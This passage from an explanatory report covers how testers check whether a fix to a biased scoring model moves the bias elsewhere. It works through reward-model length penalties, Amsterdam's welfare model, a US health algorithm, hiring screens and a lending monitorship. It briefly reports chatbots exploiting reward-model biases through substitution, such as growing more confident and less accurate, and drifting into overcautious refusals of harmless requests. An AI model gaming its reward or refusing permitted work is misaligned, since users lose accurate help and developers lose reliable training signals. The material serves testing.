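| B | −0.5 | −0.4 | +0.25 | +0.20 | Contaminated success |
| C | −0.5 | +0.4 | +0.25 | −0.20 | Substitution |
| D | 0 | +0.4 | 0 | −0.20 | Overcorrection |

All four rows use the same reward model, fix and test set, so any score calculated from these alone must be the same in every row. Only the chatbot differs, and the test set contains no information about it.

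The theorem shows that such cases exist but does not show that they are common. It applies only when the test answers differ from the starting chatbot's. If the test set is a sample of that chatbot's answers, a tester who knows β can estimate the result of training by weighting each answer by exp(score ÷ β). The estimate becomes unreliable when training favors answers that the starting chatbot rarely writes.

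Scores on a fixed test set still partly predict how well a reward model works. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025) with ten reward models of varying accuracy. The rank correlation between a model's benchmark accuracy and how well it worked was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for training. A developer can reasonably use such a benchmark to discard weak reward models, but not to confirm that a fix had no side effects.

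Ranking accuracy also doesn't detect changes in the scale of the scores. If a fix halves every score, the rankings stay the same, but training behaves as though β had doubled, and the chatbot moves less from its starting point. Removing a bias direction can shrink scores, as it did in one Skywork model. A feature might then shift less only because the whole training signal became weaker. To rule this out, the developer can rescale the corrected scores to their original spread before training.

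A companion theorem states what is sufficient. A tester can identify the outcome by measuring true quality and every other irrelevant feature in the answers of both optimized chatbots. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since those are the quantities that define the outcomes. Its assumptions are more informative:

- Scores and features stay within finite limits.
- No tracked feature duplicates another, and each can vary while the others stay the same. This is often only roughly true, since a very short answer has no room for many exclamation marks.
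- The tester knows which features are irrelevant and can measure true quality.

The theorem also concerns averages. If half of the answers became more confident and half became less so, the average might not move.

Real measurements contain random error, so the tester needs a rule for when a change counts as zero. By default, Lamparth and colleagues count a change as zero if it is within about two standard errors of zero. Small samples have larger standard errors, so this rule makes it easier to find "no shift" with a small sample. They also allow limits set as a share of the original value, which work more like a pass mark. To claim that nothing else moved, the tester needs an equivalence test for each feature.

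### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues also looked for substitution in real training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chatbot, on scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. The training method, GRPO, generates several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The researchers subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens in an answer and trained four chatbots at each setting.

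They then measured factual accuracy on TriviaQA, where the chatbot writes its own answer and states how likely it is to be right, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
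| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened the answers. At the higher setting, the chatbots also became more confident and much less accurate on TriviaQA, and their stated confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. Training without the penalty caused none of these changes, so the penalty is responsible. The changes at the lower setting were at or near the threshold of statistical significance.

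A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have approved this fix. The verdict depends on how quality is measured. If MMLU were the measure of true quality, the result would count as neutral rather than harmful substitution in the table of outcomes.

Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages hedging, which reward models already tend to mark down, so training pushes towards confident answers. The experiment supports this explanation only in part. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 0.19, from 0.24 to 0.43, but 0.15 of that came from lower accuracy and only 0.04 from higher confidence. The penalty may have damaged the chatbot's free-form answers directly and raised its confidence as a side effect. The researchers didn't test whether the reward model's preference for confidence caused the change, or whether the chatbots refused more questions.

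The size of the accuracy loss is also uncertain. The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at the higher penalty runs from 0.29 to 0.52, and the experiment covers only one chatbot, one reward model and one set of training prompts. Whatever the cause, the penalty lowers accuracy by more than any reasonable limit would allow.

The researchers also tracked how often a chatbot abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it. The rate was 58% with no penalty and 60% with the higher penalty. The intervals, 52 to 64% and 54 to 66%, are wide enough that the true rate could have risen or fallen by several points, so the result doesn't show that sycophancy stayed the same.

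In a separate analysis, Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after allowing for differences between models and posts. A length penalty could therefore favor endorsement. This correlation doesn't prove that it would, but it was a good reason to track endorsement.

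### Two published fixes under best-of-64

Lamparth and colleagues next tested two existing corrections for length: the method that subtracts the typical score at each length, and the projection that removes a bias direction inside the model. A small chatbot generated 64 answers to each question, and five reward models each selected the highest-scoring answer with and without each correction. The questions came from AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

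On AlpacaEval, subtracting the typical score reduced the average absolute correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers. The result was different among answers to the same question, which are the only answers best-of-N compares.

In a hypothetical case, length doesn't affect the reward model's scores for answers to the same question, but the model gives higher scores to answers about one topic, which also happen to be longer.

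| Question | Length | Original score | Typical score at that length | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 words | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 200 words | 3.0 | 3.6 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 300 words | 5.0 | 4.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 400 words | 5.0 | 5.2 | −0.2 |

The typical scores here come from a straight line fitted to all four answers. After the correction, length and score have no correlation across the table. Within each question, however, the shorter answer now scores 0.8 points higher, although the two answers had scored the same before the correction. The correction has created a bias toward shorter answers that will affect which answers best-of-N selects.

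The next table gives the real results on AlpacaEval. The correlations are between length and score among answers to the same question. The win rates are how often the answer picked with the fix beat the one picked without it, adjusted for length, so 50% means no difference.

| Reward model | Correlation, no fix | Correlation, typical score subtracted | Correlation, projection | Win rate, typical score subtracted | Win rate, projection |
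|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

After the typical score was subtracted, all four newer models tended to score shorter answers higher, and in three of them the correlation between length and score was stronger than before. On GSM8K, the same correction left all five models tending to score longer answers higher, and the correlation was stronger than before in the four newer models. AllenAI's accuracy on the selected answers fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

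Projection brought the AlpacaEval correlations closer to zero in all five models and improved the selected answers in four. In the fifth, the AllenAI model, it nearly eliminated the correlation, but the answers got worse. The model's small preference for shorter answers may have been useful on these questions. A correlation near zero therefore doesn't prove that a fix is good, even when the tester measures it among the right answers.

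These results call for some caution. Most of the win rates are within two points of 50%, and the win rate can change with answer length despite the adjustment. Lamparth and Fein also helped to develop the projection method, and they ran the competing method at a default strength without tuning it for each model. They measured no features other than length, so the losses could come from substitution or overcorrection. For a tester, the most important finding is that a correlation across all answers can fall almost to zero while the preference that best-of-N acts on gets stronger, and this doesn't depend on which fix is better.

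### The evidence behind 30 published fixes

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on reducing bias in reward models and related training methods to find out how often developers check whether a fix has moved the bias to another feature. None of the works reported enough to show that the fix had removed a bias without moving it or damaging quality.

| Evidence | Number of works |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
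| Quality rose after optimization, but the work didn't track enough other features | 12 |
| The work didn't measure or isolate the fix's effect on quality after optimization | 13 |

The best-of-64 test above provides the evidence of a fall for two of the five. In a third, a length penalty by Park and colleagues (2024) cut the win rate on a summarizing task from about 56% to 45% at one training setting.

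The survey shows that evidence is missing, not that the 30 fixes failed. Kim and colleagues' retraining method, one of the twelve, shortened a chatbot's answers and may be a complete success, but nobody has measured whether the shorter answers are also more confident. None of the 30 works measured confidence after optimization, although confidence is one of the features that a length correction is most likely to affect. A few did track other effects, and in one, the fix increased refusals of harmless requests by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points.

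### Spillover between social biases

A fix for one bias can also affect another without any further optimization. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tested this in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* with stereotypes about gender, race, religion and profession. They applied four kinds of fix to ten language models, targeting one type of stereotype at a time. They measured all four types in each of the 160 experiments, which gave 640 results.

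Two of the fixes remove a bias direction from the model's activations, one at a single layer and the other at five. The third edits the model's weights, and the fourth adds an instruction to avoid stereotypes. The models tested are language models rather than scoring models, but developers use similar fixes on reward models and AI judges, which they build from language models.

The test, StereoSet, gives the model a sentence about a person and three possible continuations: a stereotype, its opposite and something unrelated. Coherence is the percentage of items in which the model finds at least one of the two relevant continuations more likely than the unrelated one. The stereotype score, S, is the percentage in which it finds the stereotype more likely than its opposite, so 50 is ideal. The overall score is

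coherence × min(S, 100 − S) ÷ 50

The fixes significantly improved the overall score for the targeted stereotypes in only 20.6% of experiments. They significantly worsened the score in 31.5% of the measurements on stereotypes they did not target. On average, targeting profession stereotypes lowered the profession score by 3.16 points, and targeting race stereotypes lowered the race score by 1.70 points and the profession score by 3.20.

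The overall score also falls when a model becomes less coherent, so these figures don't show that bias moved to another group in 31.5% of cases. Suppose a model has a coherence of 90 and a stereotype score of 60, which gives an overall score of 72. If a fix completely removes the preference for stereotypes but lowers coherence to 70, the overall score falls to 70. Coherence fell in seven of the ten models, so some of the harm was a general loss of coherence. A tester should report coherence and the stereotype score separately, just as a retest separates bias from resolution.

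The weight-editing method reduced the targeted stereotype score in 72.5% of its runs, compared with 35 to 45% for the other methods. But Chand and colleagues counted any reduction as a success, even if it took the score below 50 and reversed the bias. The weight-editing method's effects also varied the most between models. In one of the runs where it most reduced an untargeted stereotype score, coherence fell by more than 20%.

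The benchmark is weak. It has only 78 items about religion, so a stereotype score near 50 could be off by about 11 points in either direction, and critics have questioned whether some of its items describe harmful stereotypes. The exact rates may not carry over to newer models. Even so, after fixing one bias, the tester should rerun the tests for every other bias in the specification, since this takes little effort.

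### How to run the check

Rerunning those tests covers direct spillover. The following steps test for substitution under optimization.

1. **Choose the features.** Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Add any other irrelevant features that correlate with the corrected one in the starting chatbot's answers, and any biases that an automatic search found in this scoring model.
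2. **Choose measures of quality that don't come from the scoring model.** Questions with known answers and blinded human comparisons are both suitable. Use more than one kind, since MMLU missed the damage that TriviaQA revealed.
3. **Set the limits.** Decide how far each feature may move and how much quality may fall before looking at any results.
4. **Optimize twice.** Use the original score once and the corrected score once, with the same questions, starting chatbot and settings. Best-of-N is the cheaper method. A short training run is closer to what will happen if the score is for training, and it needs several random starting points.
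5. **Measure the resulting answers.** Compare length and the other features among answers to the same question, and calculate an interval for each change.
6. **Check the scale.** Report the spread of scores before and after the fix, and repeat the comparison with equal spreads if they differ much.
7. **Change the conditions.** Repeat the check with a starting chatbot from another family. If the developer estimated the correction from data, build it again from a different source, such as human instead of AI ratings.
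8. **Investigate any loss of quality.** Try the fix at partial strength to find out whether it was too strong or removed useful information.

In this invented example, a developer has corrected a reward model's preference for long answers and compared the results under best-of-64.

| Measure | Original score | Corrected score | Change, with 90% interval | Limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
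| Average length | 240 words | 190 words | −50 (−56 to −44) | At least 30 words shorter | Pass |
| Stated confidence | 71% | 73% | +2 (0.5 to 3.5) | Within 4 points | Pass |
| Agreement with a user's wrong suggestion | 30% | 34% | +4 (−1 to 9) | Within 5 points | Insufficient information |
| Correct answers | 62% | 63% | +1 (−1 to 3) | No more than 2 points lower | Pass |

The developer can't yet rule out that the bias has moved, because agreement with the user may have risen by as much as 9 points. The next step is to collect more questions for the agreement test. Confidence has probably risen a little, but by less than the developer had decided to accept.

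Even if a scoring model passes the check on every tracked feature, the bias may still have moved to an untracked one. Lamparth and colleagues propose the wording "no substitution within the measured panel", and a developer should name the features in that panel when reporting the result. Miao and colleagues (2025), whom they cite, found that chatbots trained with a length penalty drifted into overcautious refusals, which a panel of length, confidence and sycophancy would miss. Reading a sample of the optimized answers is the best way to catch such shifts.

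The check also needs a measure of true quality, and developers often train on a reward model because they lack one. But the check only involves scoring a few hundred answers at the end, so they can use a measure that would be too slow or expensive to apply to every answer in training. An AI judge can help if it passes its own stress test, but a judge with the same biases as the reward model will give high scores to the answers that exploit them.

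Best-of-N is also a milder test than prolonged training because it can only choose among answers the starting chatbot already writes, while training can make very rare answers common. A pass under best-of-64 is good evidence for a product that uses best-of-64, but a developer who plans a long training run should repeat the measurements during that run.

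## Testing and correcting scores given to people

When a scoring model grades answers, a tester can rewrite an answer and see whether the score changes. When the model scores people, the tester can do this only with details such as the name on a job application. A tester can't change an applicant's nationality and keep the rest of their life the same, because nationality may have affected where they lived, what work they found and how much they saved.

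Swapping an attribute is also useless if the model never receives it. Amsterdam built a model to pick out welfare applications for investigation. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), it used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses, but not gender or nationality. Two applications that differed only in nationality would always get the same score, so the model would pass a matched-pair test. It still made more mistakes about some groups than others, because its inputs can be related to nationality. To detect this, testers compare the model's results for groups of real people.

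### Four ways to count wrongful flags

In Amsterdam, a flagged application went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. A flag was wrong if the application turned out not to warrant investigation. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports, gives results for the city's first model. The table converts them into counts per 1,000 applicants in each group.

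| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, investigation warranted | 209 | 354 |
| Flagged, investigation not warranted | 137 | 177 |
| Not flagged, investigation warranted | 261 | 243 |
| Not flagged, investigation not warranted | 393 | 226 |

Testers can turn these counts into at least four measures.

| Measure | Calculation | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Group treated worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
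| Flag rate | All flags ÷ all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | Wrong flags ÷ applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | Wrong flags ÷ all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |
| False positive share | Wrong flags ÷ all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |

The model looked biased against non-Dutch applicants by one measure and against Dutch applicants by another. Among applicants with nothing to investigate, it flagged 44% of those who were not Dutch and 26% of those who were. But among the applicants it flagged, the flag was wrong for 40% of the Dutch and 33% of the others.

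The measures disagree because human reviewers judged an investigation to be warranted more often for one group than the other, at 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data and 47% of the Dutch ones. Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients, so the data probably contain a far higher share of problem cases than ordinary applications do.

As long as true rates differ, a model that wrongly flags anyone can't be equal on all four measures. The false positive share is the false positive rate multiplied by the share of applicants with nothing to investigate:

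- Dutch: 25.86% × 53.0% = 13.7%
- Non-Dutch: 43.88% × 40.3% = 17.7%

If the city had brought the false positive rate to 30% in both groups, the false positive shares would have been 15.9% and 12.1%. Making the shares equal would require a different rate for each group.

The false discovery rate (FDR) conflicts with the false positive rate (FPR) in a similar way. If b is a group's true rate and d is the share of its warranted cases that the model flags, then

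FPR = [b ÷ (1 − b)] × [FDR ÷ (1 − FDR)] × d

If two groups have the same FDR and the same d, the group with the higher true rate must have the higher FPR. With Amsterdam's true rates, the FPR would be 1.67 times as high for non-Dutch applicants as for Dutch applicants.

Lighthouse Reports overstates this conflict when it claims that reducing a gap in the false positive rate will "invariably" worsen the gap in the false discovery rate, the flag rate or both. Suppose the city had cancelled a quarter of the flags on non-Dutch applicants at random. The false positive rate for these applicants would have fallen to 33%, their flag rate to 40% and their false positive share to 13%, all closer to the Dutch figures, while their false discovery rate would have stayed the same. But the city would have flagged only 44% of the warranted non-Dutch cases instead of 59%.

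### The measure Amsterdam chose

The city decided to equalize the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure is also easier to calculate than the false positive rate, because a tester only has to check the flagged applications. The false positive rate also requires knowing how many unflagged applicants had nothing to investigate.

Equal shares of wrongly flagged people in each group can hide unequal risks for those who have done nothing wrong. If the model wrongly flagged 14% of each group, the true rates above would imply a false positive rate of 26% for Dutch applicants and 35% for the others.

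The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations. The city then ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

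The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which organizations rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers' mistakes showed the opposite bias, affecting Dutch applicants and women more often.

### Reweighting the training data

To remove the nationality bias, the city reweighted its training data. Reweighting gives some examples more influence than others without changing their labels. In the standard version, as Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, the weight of an example is

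(group's share of the data × label's share of the data) ÷ share of the data with both

In this invented example, the training data contain 1,000 past investigations, 600 of which involved people with a Western nationality. Half of all investigations were warranted.

| Group and label | Actual number | Number if label and nationality were unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, warranted | 270 | 300 | 1.11 |
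| Western, not warranted | 330 | 300 | 0.91 |
| Non-Western, warranted | 230 | 200 | 0.87 |
| Non-Western, not warranted | 170 | 200 | 1.18 |

After weighting, warranted cases make up half of each group, so inputs related to nationality are less useful to the model for predicting a problem. Amsterdam's weights moved in the same directions.

Reweighting pushes a model towards equal flag rates, which was not the measure the city had chosen. Whether it corrects a bias depends on why the labels differed. It may correct some of the bias if staff had too readily labeled non-Western applicants' cases as warranted, but if the difference was real, reweighting keeps the model from learning it and causes new errors.

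Ionescu and colleagues studied the second situation in 3,000 simulated data sets with accurate labels. In one set-up, a fifth of the people belonged to a group in which 13.5% had the outcome, such as an illness, compared with 10% of everyone else. Reweighting narrowed the gap between the two groups' miss rates (the share of cases the model missed), but about three quarters of the narrowing came from missing more cases in the smaller group. Its miss rate rose by 6 percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. Overall accuracy barely changed, and the pattern held for six types of model.

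When a scoring model misses a case, a patient may go untreated, while a welfare applicant is not investigated. In both settings, the gap in error rates between two groups can close because one group's results improved or because the other's got worse. A retest should therefore report each group's error rates before and after the fix, along with the gap.

In Amsterdam's retest, the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In *Researchworthiness*, its Algorithm Register entry, the city wrote that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

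There were already reasons to doubt the reweighting. Lighthouse Reports later found that it had substantially widened the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. It had also widened the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined. The city also appears to have retested the model on the same applications that had revealed the bias.

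### The pilot and the end of the project

In mid-2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 incoming applications through the reweighted model. The bias had reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

The city had wanted fewer investigations and a higher share that found something, but the number of investigations rose, and the model was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city stopped the pilot in November 2023 and abandoned the project in the fall of 2024. It estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

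Caseworkers took over again, although the city's analysis had found that they also wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. It is unclear whether the city could have compared the caseworkers with the model directly. The Pulitzer Center article describes caseworkers reviewing the same applications during the pilot, but Lighthouse Reports' analysis describes the model as fully replacing them.

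### Why the bias might have reversed

The cut-off probably explains the extra investigations. The model flagged every score above 0.56, and more than half of the cases in its training data warranted investigation. Ordinary applications contain far fewer problems, so it flagged too many people. Lighthouse Reports argues that a higher cut-off would easily have fixed this, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain.

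However, a cut-off can also affect which group a bias works against. The table gives invented numbers of wrongly flagged applicants per 1,000 in each group.

| Cut-off | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 140 | 110 |
| 0.70 | 40 | 60 |

The same model is biased against Dutch applicants at one cut-off and against non-Dutch applicants at the other. A general rise in scores between the first test and the pilot would have had the same effect as lowering the cut-off. A tester can check whether the bias changes with the cut-off by calculating each group's false positive share at every possible cut-off.

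The applicants may also have changed, since the first test used applications from 2021 and 2022. But a general fall in the share of applicants who warranted investigation would have brought back the original bias. Suppose the reweighted model had wrongly flagged 14% of each group in the retest, with the false positive rates of 26% and 35% calculated above. If 90% of both groups in the pilot had nothing to investigate, the model would have wrongly flagged 24% of Dutch applicants and 31% of the others at the same rates. The reversal therefore requires some other change, such as more Dutch applicants whose assets or addresses resembled those of past problem cases.

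Another possible explanation is the change of reviewers. The city acknowledged that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. Experts judged the flagged applications in the first test, when nothing depended on the result, while enforcement staff judged them in the pilot. If those staff cleared flagged women more readily than flagged men, more women would have counted as wrongly flagged even if the model had treated both the same. The pilot's bias ran in the same directions as the bias the city had found in its existing process, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

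Chance may also have contributed to the 22% difference between women and men. Lighthouse Reports gives no confidence interval for this figure, and its reliability depends on how many people the model wrongly flagged. The table shows three possibilities for an invented pilot with 800 men and 800 women. In each, the model is 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

| Men wrongly flagged | Women wrongly flagged | Difference, with 95% interval |
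|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.2% | 2.2 points (−0.9 to 5.3) |
| 20% | 24.4% | 4.4 points (0.3 to 8.5) |
| 30% | 36.6% | 6.6 points (2.0 to 11.2) |

In the first row, the difference could easily be due to chance. The city also compared several groups, which raises the risk of at least one false alarm.

Two further tests would help distinguish between these explanations. Running the original and the reweighted model on the same pilot applications would show whether reweighting contributed to the reversal. Reviewers could also judge a random sample of applications from both periods, using one set of written rules and without seeing the flags. This would distinguish a change in the applicants from a change in the judging.

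Data protection law prevented the city from releasing individual records, so it ran Lighthouse Reports' tests itself and returned only totals. The city couldn't reproduce its original split of the data into training and test cases, and some results for the reweighted model differed from those in its earlier bias report. The retest clearly failed to predict what happened in the pilot, but the published evidence isn't enough to tell whether reweighting caused the reversal.

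### A model that accurately predicted the wrong thing

Reweighting doesn't change the labels, so it can't help much if they measure the wrong quantity. This was the problem with an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The program was meant for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

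*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared an algorithm's scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The algorithm had little bias in predicting costs, which was its target. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, average costs the following year were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the score that automatically qualified patients for the program, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8.

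Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of conditions, so an accurate forecast of costs ranked Black patients below equally sick White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including barriers to getting care and lower trust in the health system.

A tester needs a measure of health separate from cost to discover the algorithm's bias against Black patients. Comparing selection rates would have suggested that the algorithm favored them, because they made up 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those who qualified automatically. Comparing false positive or false discovery rates would not have revealed the bias either if the tester had treated high costs as the true outcome.

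The study's best-known result is that Black patients' share of the automatic places would rise from 17.7% to 46.5% without the bias. This figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which isn't available when a prediction is made. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, present 46.5% as the result of replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but the models that Obermeyer and colleagues trained produced smaller changes.

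They trained three models in the same way on different targets. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each.

| Target | Share who are Black | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

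Changing the model's target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those it selected. The new model was worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones, which was the program's purpose.

The researchers also worked with the algorithm's manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. Changing the model's prediction target to a combination of health and cost, while keeping the inputs and training process the same, cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

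Human review corrected little of the bias. Doctors could enroll patients who scored above a lower cut-off. Of the patients in the program, 19.2% were Black. Choosing patients at random among those with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, while choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that every audit should ask who chose the target and what alternatives they considered. In Amsterdam, asking this might have drawn attention to the labels, which recorded whether staff thought an application warranted investigation, not whether the applicant was entitled to benefits. Reweighting could not change what the labels recorded.

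### Fair on average but not for every job

A model can also look fair because the tester has combined results that should stay separate. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found this in data from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for employers. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. A model then compared each applicant's play with that of people already in the job and either recommended the applicant or didn't.

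The researchers analyzed about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. They used the adverse impact ratio, which here is a group's recommendation rate divided by the highest rate of any group. Under US guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation if the difference is also statistically significant.

| Group | Recommended | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 |
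| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 |

Every group passes this test, but US guidelines apply the standard to each job separately. When tested that way, the models disadvantaged Black applicants in 10.62% of positions and Asian applicants in 5.32%. These positions received about 26% of Black applicants' applications and 15% of Asian applicants'. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most successful group for each of these jobs, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward.

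The percentages cover only positions where enough applicants reported their race, which meant 772 positions for Black applicants and 883 for Asian applicants. They are corrected for multiple tests and would otherwise be 17.6% and 8.5%.

In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, the journalist Dunham (2026) reports a hypothetical example from Bana, one of the researchers. A model might favor a group for warehouse jobs and reject it too often for finance jobs. With invented numbers, the averages could look like this.

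| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Black rate ÷ White rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 70 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.17 |
| Finance | 35 of 100 | 55 of 100 | 0.64 |
| Both | 105 of 200 | 115 of 200 | 0.91 |

Bana said this was roughly the pattern in the data. But large reversals must have been uncommon, because only 0.5% of positions disadvantaged White applicants. Much of the disparity probably didn't show in the average because most positions had smaller gaps.

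The vendor had tried to remove bias from each model before employers used it. The researchers don't yet know why disparities remained (Stanford University, 2026). Perhaps the applicants for a particular job differed from the people in the data the vendor had used to check the model, as may have happened in Amsterdam.

The adverse impact ratio compares flag rates, but here a flag favors the applicant. The ratio is easy to calculate because it doesn't require knowing who would have done the job well. For the same reason, it can't show whether the models rejected suitable people. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' ability, and they note that adverse impact can justify an investigation without proving that an employer broke the law.

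They recommend that auditors calculate the ratio for each position. New York City requires bias audits of hiring tools, but an example in its guidance appears to combine data from several employers, which could hide the differences they found.

Dividing the data more finely makes the results less certain because each group is smaller. The researchers included positions with as few as 30 applicants from a group. Suppose a model recommends 58% of 30 White applicants. If the rate for another group of 30 is about 12 percentage points lower, the ratio of that rate to the White rate falls below 0.8, but the difference becomes statistically significant only at about 25 points. A position can therefore have a serious disparity that the test fails to detect. As in the retest of the padding bias, the verdict for such a position should be "insufficient information" rather than a pass.

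Combinations of attributes raise the same difficulty. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, warned that equal results for migrants overall would not guarantee fair treatment of migrant women. In a pilot with 1,600 applications, a tester could check a few combinations, but further ones would soon include too few people to test. Regression models like those for AI judges can help by using data from similar positions or groups, although their estimates then depend on how similar these are.

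Group averages also don't show whether the same people are rejected repeatedly. Of the people who applied to ten positions through pymetrics, 4% were recommended for none, more than if the decisions had been independent. The company reused each applicant's game results for 330 days, so similar models kept scoring the same information. In an earlier experiment, researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies that did not all rely on one vendor, and the number of applicants whom every company rejected was close to what independent decisions would produce. A tester with access to several decisions about each person should therefore measure each group's rejection rate and also count the people who are rejected every time.

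## How much accuracy a fairer model may give up

Less accurate cost predictions were acceptable for the health algorithm, but a lender has a harder choice. Its model is supposed to predict who will repay, so the lender has a legitimate reason to want the accuracy that a fairer version may give up.

The monitoring of Upstart from 2020 to 2024 is one of the few publicly documented cases of anyone facing this choice with a credit model already in use. Upstart's online platform scores applicants for consumer loans on behalf of banks and investors, using education data as well as credit records. In February 2020, the advocacy group Student Borrower Protection Center reported that borrowers from historically Black colleges and Hispanic-serving institutions paid more than otherwise similar borrowers. Upstart disputed this. In December, the company, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund agreed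 to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor, working with Sentrana and BLDS.

Before testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' admission test scores. It grouped them by graduates' incomes instead, with an adjustment that made minority-serving colleges equal to the others on average. The monitor tested only the model with these changes, so its reports don't show whether the changes helped.

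### The three legal steps

US lending law has traditionally recognized two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means using a protected attribute such as race, or a variable that predicts repayment only or mainly because it stands in for one. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), the third of its four reports, tests for disparate impact in three steps:

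1. Does the model disproportionately harm a protected group?
2. If so, does it serve a legitimate business need?
3. If it does, could a less discriminatory alternative also serve that need?

In court, the lender has to prove the business need, and the person suing has to show that an alternative exists. The monitor assumed that Upstart could prove its need, because predicting default and early repayment would probably count as legitimate. The case therefore depended on the third step, whether an alternative existed.

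### The adverse impact ratio and the 0.90 trigger

In the first step, the monitor divided each group's approval rate by that of a comparison group, which in this invented example is White applicants.

| | Applicants | Approved | Approval rate | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Black | 1,000 | 340 | 34% | 0.85 |

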